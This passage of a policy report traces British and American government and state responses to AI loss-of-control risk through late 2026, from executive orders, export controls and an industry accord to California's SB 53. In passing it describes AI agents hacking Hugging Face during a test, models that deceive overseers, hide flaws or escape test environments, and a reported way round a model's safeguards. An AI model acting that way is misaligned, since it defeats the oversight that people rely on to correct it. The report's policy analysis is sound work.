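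Narayan had a point about where the danger lies. If foreign companies are likely to build superintelligence first, a ban that applies only in Britain will not prevent it. The bill might affect some research at Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but the company's American owner could move the work. This is why the signatories also asked for an international agreement. A domestic ban could help Britain argue for one, since ministers would be asking other countries to accept a rule that Britain already followed.

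### Seventeen days without access

The voluntary system came into question in September 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The exchange followed a warning by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, of a more than 10 percent chance that AI would threaten human extinction within ten years. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security".

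On 24 September, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked American developers to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on privileged access. They suggest that it put more effort into other work, such as setting standards for private testing firms and researching ways to trace what AI agents do.

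This is a serious problem for a policy of testing models before legislating. During those 17 days, the institute's scientists lacked access to new models that they were competent to examine. A British law requiring access might not have solved the problem, because an American company caught between that law and a White House request could delay its British release. But without a law, the institute had only goodwill to rely on when the White House made its request.

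It responded by seeking more voluntary cooperation. On 12 October it published a plan to develop good practice with companies, because risks were now appearing earlier, "during AI development itself". Testing a model just before release is too late if the model can cause damage inside the company before then. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes practices that might later contribute to formal technical standards, but adds that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

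### The October clause on AI and cyber incidents

Meanwhile, ministers were preparing some compulsory powers. In a speech that month Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026) that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

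The clause the government tabled on 19 October at least partly supplied the missing power. It was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and water. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* (2026), it was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set out the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

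Commentators disagreed about how much power this gave ministers. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) described very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. The developer of a model used by an energy company could come under the rules as a critical supplier. Miller's *Cyber security* described a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Both are opinion pieces, and Miller works for a company that monitors agents. Both accounts may be right if an incident triggers the power and ministers can then examine the model involved. Much will depend on the secondary legislation.

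Smith also objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which left very little time for debate. She feared that developers would hold back models from a country that made demands on them, and cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of US releases in the United Kingdom and 11 percent in the EU. The British delays happened without this clause, so they can't be used to estimate its effect. The EU figure is a better guide, because developers there already face a law on their models, and it suggests a real but modest effect.

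Miller thought the clause too weak. It would be hard to say that a business had lost oversight of its agents if it had never monitored them, and reporting of near misses, which give the earliest warning, would remain voluntary. When MPs debated the bill in November, Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident the clause would cover. According to Miller, the minister replied that he might have to write to her.

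At the start of December the bill had not become law, so the United Kingdom remained on the fourth step of the scale. Even if it passes, the case for the fifth step is uncertain. The phrase "loss of oversight or control" is much closer to the AI safety community's concern than the wording of an ordinary computer security law. But the government's stated purpose is to prevent cyber incidents, and an agent that damages a hospital's network need not be more capable than today's agents. The clause would count as uptake if ministers connect it with the long-term risk in the secondary legislation or its guidance. A Commons committee also listed ten gaps in British safeguards and called for a dedicated bill, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

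### Burnham's statement of 30 November 2026

Burnham gave his fullest account of the danger to the Liaison Committee, made up of senior MPs who chair the other Commons committees and question the Prime Minister. He told them that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. His main evidence was a four-page letter from the AI Security Institute's two directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which they had sent him the day before and his office published that afternoon.

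The directors hedged the letter's central claim, writing that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could on the current course advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They were more certain that current safety techniques had significant limitations, and said there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter. Burnham read the main hedge aloud to the MPs on the committee.

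The business magazine Inc. Russia summarizes the letter's evidence in detail. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 percent of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet recorded any fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

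The directors thought things could go wrong even without full automation. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems, and any errors those systems miss may affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their best models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments could learn what the most capable systems can do long after companies have started relying on them. This is a problem for an institute that built its reputation on testing models just before release.

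According to the same summary, the letter also gave reasons for doubt. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow progress, as could the models' weakness at interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures came from the developers' own internal assessments. This last caveat matters most because the government had wanted to stop relying on companies to check their own work. Its scientists still depended heavily on the companies' figures for the most important question, how quickly AI is taking over AI research.

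Burnham proposed four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

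The first guardrail is essentially what the AI safety community calls alignment, plus the ability to correct a system that fails. It is the hardest to turn into a rule, since the institute had just told the Prime Minister that nobody has reliable evidence that current methods will achieve it for much more capable systems. A treaty could require developers to report incidents or admit inspectors now, but requiring them to guarantee control would be useful only if the treaty also required them to stop when they can't. Burnham's published guardrails include no such requirement.

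Burnham wanted the G20 to agree to these principles in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The leaders' summit was not until that November, and he accepted that the world could not wait so long to act. The institute was to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Inc. Russia describes the drafts as voluntary standards for monitoring advanced models, being transparent about automated research and managing risk. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

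At home, Burnham set up and chaired a Cabinet committee on AI to pursue its opportunities and manage its dangers. Downing Street pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much would go to testing. Some of the urgency came from a cyberattack the previous week that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham said there was evidence that it was AI-assisted. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days before the hearing and planned to speak to Altman.

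This statement went further than any other British statement since 2021. The 2023 white paper had listed existential risk among improbable events to monitor, and three years later a Prime Minister made human control of AI the main goal of a G20 presidency. Yet the measures aimed at developers were still requests. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, which would not require any other government's agreement.

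The Compact does require it. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, but WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's warning with President Donald Trump's statement in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

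## The White House and federal agencies: from reporting duties to voluntary agreements

From early 2024 until January 2025, the American government could require developers to report on their most capable models. President Donald Trump ended that requirement on his first day back in office. By December 2026, his administration relied mainly on agreements that companies were free to leave. In June, it had also used export law in a way that forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

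### The case for knowing before release

President Joe Biden's officials held that the government must know what the most capable models can do before anyone releases them. Two arguments for this are ones British ministers made for their institute: companies should not be the only ones checking their own work, and some tests require secret knowledge. Developers also have commercial reasons to release models quickly, and mistakes can be permanent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, it cannot recall the copies others make. An agency that hears of a dangerous capability months before release has time to fix vulnerable software or press the developer for better safeguards.

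Officials could hold this position without settling the dispute between Carlsmith and Thorstad over whether capable systems will seek power, because test results are useful either way. If the danger turned out to be small, companies would have lost some staff time. But information protects people only if someone can act on it, and Biden's officials had no general power to stop a release.

### Executive Order 14110

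The Biden administration first sought voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 21 July 2023 it announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to protect model weights from theft, and to share information about risks with the government and one another. The tests were to cover subjects including biological weapons, cyberattacks, bias and whether a model could copy itself. Eight more companies joined in September.

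On 30 October Biden made part of this a legal duty through Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry and demand information from it for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to start requiring reports within 90 days.

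The duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". These were models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and evading "human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third is very close to what the AI safety community means by loss of control.

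Developers had to report on:

- their current and planned training of such models, and the security around it
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done about those results

Until the government issued its own testing guidance, companies had to report any test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

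To determine which models were covered before anyone had tested them, the order used a compute threshold, provisionally set at 10^26 training operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could theoretically perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take nearly twelve days to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice.

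By outside estimates, no model on the market in October 2023 had reached that threshold. The duty was therefore aimed at systems more capable than those in use, and one stated concern was that such systems might escape human control. Companies that wilfully ignored a demand under the Defense Production Act risked fines, and their staff risked prison. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun to compel reports. The United States thus reached the fifth step of the scale of uptake, a binding duty, before the other three governments.

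The duty was narrow, though. A company that reported a model able to deceive its overseers would have complied in full, and could have released the model the next day. Long-term risk was also only one part of a very long order. Biden's opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, displaced workers and national security, but not extinction. The legal basis was fragile too. Critics thought the order stretched a law about wartime production by using it to demand test results from software companies. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, which a new president could do with a signature.

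### The AI Safety Institute and the 2024 memorandum

In London on 1 November 2023, as the Bletchley Park summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute. The institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and a prominent member of the AI safety community, became its head of AI safety in April 2024. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested models from both companies.

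Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 made the institute the companies' main point of contact in government for safety testing. It required the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and malicious behaviour by a model acting autonomously. They were also to cover a model's ability to automate the development of other models with the same dangerous abilities, which is a form of recursive self-improvement.

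The same memorandum urged the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster so that the United States would stay ahead of its rivals. Biden's officials thus already treated long-term risk as a matter of national security and wanted to beat China in AI. They thought the government could do so while also testing models.

### The case for staying ahead

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* interprets this as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation. On 23 January he signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". In December 2025 Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register,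 2025), which ties American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains".

The administration argues that the most capable AI will bring great military and economic power, and that China is trying to build it and would not stop if Americans did. On this view, US regulation helps China catch up because it slows only companies under US jurisdiction. If China took the lead, its government would decide how people use the most powerful systems, and Americans would have little say in their safety.

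Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, made this argument in October 2026, saying that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make it easier to deal with the technology's other risks (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). This version of the argument is compatible with believing that advanced AI is dangerous. Someone who put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent could accept it if they thought the chance would be higher with China in the lead.

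How much regulation slows a company depends on the regulation. A six-month pause would take away much of American developers' lead, while reporting tests they had already run would barely slow them. The argument is therefore much stronger against the Future of Life Institute's letter than against Biden's order. It is also weaker if the lead is long. Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China "by a pretty good period". If he is right, American developers could use some of that time to check their models and still come first.

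A lead over China also doesn't help an American company that can't control its own model. Defenders of the policy can answer that only the country in the lead can slow down without falling behind once the danger becomes acute. That is a fair answer if the United States intends to slow down at some point, but the administration has not said what would make it do so.

### What became of the institute

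In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for regulation. The center kept its role as the industry's contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on what he called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also became responsible for assessing foreign models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable than American ones and easier for attackers to hijack.

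The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published on 23 July 2025, consists mostly of measures to speed up research, build data centres and export American technology. It also recommends that the center evaluate frontier models for national security risks. *Winning the Race* acknowledges that developers don't fully understand how their most advanced systems work, and recommends a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on methods of controlling AI systems.

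The AI safety community had wanted public money for that research for years, but the plan's reason for it was concern that the armed forces could not rely on systems whose behaviour nobody could predict. People who want dependable weapons and people who fear extinction might well fund the same project, so the project alone is weak evidence that officials feared extinction.

### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

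By the spring of 2026, AI models had become good enough at finding software vulnerabilities to change the administration's approach. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump had taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives. Trump signed a version on 2 June. Mitchell describes the May draft as broader, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two versions nearly identical.

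Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified set of tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

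All of this is voluntary, and Trump added a clause under which nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The reporters Sanger and Volz described the order as "full of loopholes", notably because it leaves out open-source models, whose weights anyone can download.

This order improves on Biden's in one respect, because a test measures a model's abilities directly, while a compute threshold is only a rough guide to danger. But the NSA's tests cover only cyber capabilities. The new order omits biological weapons, self-replication and deception of overseers, all of which Biden's order covered. The tests are also secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the agency has added these subjects since.

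### How Fable 5 went offline

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick signed it. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The restriction applied anywhere in the world, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

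Anthropic disabled both models for everybody, which the letter had not ordered, because it had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the company said it believed officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. It later traced this to a report by researchers at Amazon, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

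Anthropic thought the evidence trivial. It said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that other companies' models could find the same flaws without any trick. It added that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but Lutnick published no competing account of the technical evidence at the time. The company wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that Congress had set out in law.

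The legal basis was new. Lutnick cited a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, called the action a significant new use of export powers. S&P Global (2026) reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand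 and that the law did not require them to.

On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners. By 1 July the Commerce Department had withdrawn the controls altogether. Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the models' "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW adds that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

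So an administration that opposed compulsory review had used a much more coercive power than Biden ever did. Lutnick technically did not break the promise in Trump's order, because the clause on licensing covers only the section it appears in and he relied on other laws. But developers deciding whether to take part in voluntary review now knew what the government could do without their consent. Taking part did not guarantee protection either, since Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the American government and the British institute.

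The episode is less informative about long-term risk, because Lutnick was concerned that foreigners might misuse an existing model for cyberattacks. His letter was not based on what later models might do or whether people could control them.

### Trump's answer about extinction

Hubinger's warning about extinction was one of several that reached Washington in the late summer of 2026. More than 1,300 computer scientists had asked the industry to slow down and the government to step in. On 10 September a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He worried that the country would be "in a very bad position" if it failed to win. This response from the person with the most power over federal policy is dismissal, the lowest step on the scale.

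Former officials told Sanger and Volz that some people in the White House and elsewhere in the administration wanted to do more about AI safety but did not want to cross President Trump. Michael Garcia, who had left the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in June, said there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He also said technology executives phoned Trump to complain about possible policies, which officials then changed or dropped. His account is consistent with the reports of calls before the postponed signing in May. The accounts of a few former officials can't establish how common this concern about safety was, and it has little effect on developers if officials keep it to themselves.

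Sacks, who continued to advise Trump, dismissed a departing Anthropic researcher's public warning as a media operation to scare people into accepting regulation. But when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace that month, he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The two remarks are consistent, because Sacks did not mind companies slowing down as long as the government didn't make them.

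But a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, which was why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a global slowdown. A rule that binds every company removes this disadvantage at home, but companies still face competition from China.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), a report in a partisan outlet that quotes the text at length, gives its four steps. Each company will:

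1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. Empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls as well.
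4. Give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing the controls and receiving reports from the internal team and the auditors.

The accord created no legal duties (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the accord's steps into law later.

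The accord does go further than the July 2023 commitments in one way. Those were mostly about testing models before release, whereas companies now promise to monitor them during training too. This is useful because the OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

The audits are weaker than they sound because an auditor will judge whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a company that set modest aims for its controls can pass. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. They promised only to meet regularly and develop standards.

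The same day, Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The order applies to every agency, including the former AI Safety Institute. Trump uses the term for the whole field, including products that people already have on their phones, not just the future systems that the AI safety community calls superintelligence. An official who uses it in an American document from this period may therefore not have long-term risk in mind.

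### Clayton's task force

On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton, a corporate lawyer with no background in technology, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The other members Trump named were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and the under secretary of defense for research. A month earlier, Clayton had called AI a "national security issue" and rejected a pause in its development because other countries would carry on.

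Trump told the force to keep the United States in the lead and protect the interests of Americans. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, which puts the deadline around the start of February 2027.

The Justice Department then announced its own task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's purpose as coordinating prosecutions and protecting American technology from misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The task force will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Its work doesn't obviously cover a model that acts against its developer's wishes without a criminal's involvement.

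In early December Clayton's force met the AI companies to discuss next steps. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a report by the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the companies promised to set up their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. The board committees are to meet by 31 January 2027. These dates make it possible to check whether the companies keep their promises, but the accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

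### Whether the concern survived as national security

Some of the concern survived the change of president. The accord Trump signed covers monitoring "alignment" and preventing models from hacking on their own initiative. Loss of control also overlaps with cybersecurity. A model has to be good at breaking into computers to escape a sealed-off test environment and spread to other machines, so the NSA's tests may identify some models that could do this, whatever the tests' purpose.

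But the overlap is only partial. Suppose a company uses a model to help design the next one, and the model hides flaws from the people checking its work. The model doesn't break into any computer systems, no foreign national has access to it, and no criminal is involved. Biden's order explicitly covered that kind of deception, and his memorandum directed the institute to test whether models could automate AI development. Trump's June order covers neither, and export controls would be poorly suited to a danger that stays inside an American data centre. The companies might catch the deception through their own monitoring under the accord, but they would have to look for it and report what they found.

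The report that Clayton's force is due to deliver in early 2027 is the best place to look for better evidence. If it gives loss of control as a reason for a policy, and not just as something people worry about, the concern will have a place in federal policy that doesn't depend on China. It would be stronger evidence if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published test results on deception, self-replication and automated AI research, or if the NSA added those subjects to its criteria for a covered model. The strongest evidence would be a decision to hold back an American model because of its own behaviour, in a case that involved no foreign government or criminal.

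On the evidence available in December 2026, the White House is on the third step of the scale at most. The accord is soft law, and one of its stated purposes is to prevent unintended behaviour by AI systems. Even that placement is generous, because the behaviour it describes had already happened when Trump signed, so the text may be a response only to the summer's incidents and not to concerns about more capable future systems. The center could still count as a dedicated body, the fourth step, if its staff work on loss of control as well as on weapons and Chinese models.

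## The US Congress and the states

From 2023, members of Congress discussed catastrophic risks from AI in hearings and closed meetings, and introduced a series of bills on the subject. By December 2026 Congress had passed no law requiring developers to address these risks. California has had such a law since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed their own. Much of the debate in Washington is now about whether a federal law should replace the state laws.

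### The hearing, the forums and the roadmap

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Sam Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. He proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models, and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman's reply was about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. Altman said he most feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but did not mention extinction.

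That summer, Michael Frank argued in CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* that Congress should begin with existential risk because both parties took it seriously. He thought support would erode if legislators began with issues that divided them. He also admitted to "a dearth of mature ideas for limiting extinction risk". That was the weak point in his plan, because senators who agree that a danger is serious still need a measure to vote for.

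Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums between September and December 2023 to look for remedies. At the first, he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and by his account everyone raised a hand, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Hawley stayed away and objected to giving the largest technology companies a private audience. The eighth forum, on 6 December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Participants published written statements, but the public could not hear the discussion, so outsiders cannot judge how far it persuaded the senators.

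Schumer and three colleagues published their roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. They wanted at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research. They asked Senate committees to consider rules based on what a model can do, and to work out when the law should require testing before release. They also asked for a better definition of AGI, an estimate of how likely and how dangerous it would be, and a policy based on the answers. This passage supports Frazier's claim about the AI safety community's influence much better than the section heading he cited. But the senators asked only for further study, so the roadmap counts as a mention on the scale of uptake.

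### The bills that followed

On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a much more far-reaching bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would make developers submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The testers would look for loss of control and scheming, in which a model deceives its overseers. The department would also have to propose permanent oversight to Congress, and could consider nationalisation if superintelligence seemed near. The bill did not pass.

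Congress did pass one small measure that December, a provision in the annual defence authorisation act requiring the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AI more advanced than any existing system, including AGI. The committee is to advise on how the armed forces should adopt and govern such systems, and it has no authority over the companies that build them.

More proposals came in 2026. Those before Congress in September included the AI Guardrails Act, the Secure AI Development Act, the Stop Rogue AI Act and a permanent ban on superintelligence (Scribner, 2026, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*). After Hubinger's warning that month, Senator Bernie Sanders called on his colleagues to meet about the danger. The top Democrats on several House committees asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National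 Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes as partly a rapid-response group for AI failures.

Some of the delay is procedural. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the House Science Committee approved eleven of the resulting bills in July, mostly on research and education, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Most bills also need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate.

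Congress passes laws on other subjects despite those obstacles, but AI safety bills faced an additional one. The White House and much of the industry wanted a federal law mainly to override state laws, while many members of Congress who wanted strict duties for developers refused to give up the state laws to get them.

### California's SB 1047 and the veto

The state laws began with SB 1047, a much stricter bill that Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was among its sponsors. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and modified versions of them that cost more than $10 million to make.

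Wiener's bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers would have had to:

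- secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely, all before training began
- test the model before using or releasing it, and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

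Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

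Compute thresholds do have the weakness he described in his first objection, but that can't fully explain the veto, because a year later he signed a law with the same threshold. His second objection makes sense for hiring software, which is harmless until somebody uses it to reject applicants. It makes less sense for loss of control, because a model that escapes from its developer is dangerous however its customers planned to use it.

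### What survived in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

Newsom asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice on a replacement. Their report in June 2025 favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote these measures into SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

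SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model evading the control of its developer or user, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

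Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model's risks and send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state. All developers of such models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. It has no audit or shutdown requirement and does not ban the release of dangerous models. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of its annual revenue.

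Those omissions matter because each company decides how strict its own framework is. Still, a company that breaks a published promise now faces a penalty, which no federal law provides. California reached the fifth step on the scale, a binding duty, when SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty. The law explicitly covers long-term risk, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades control.

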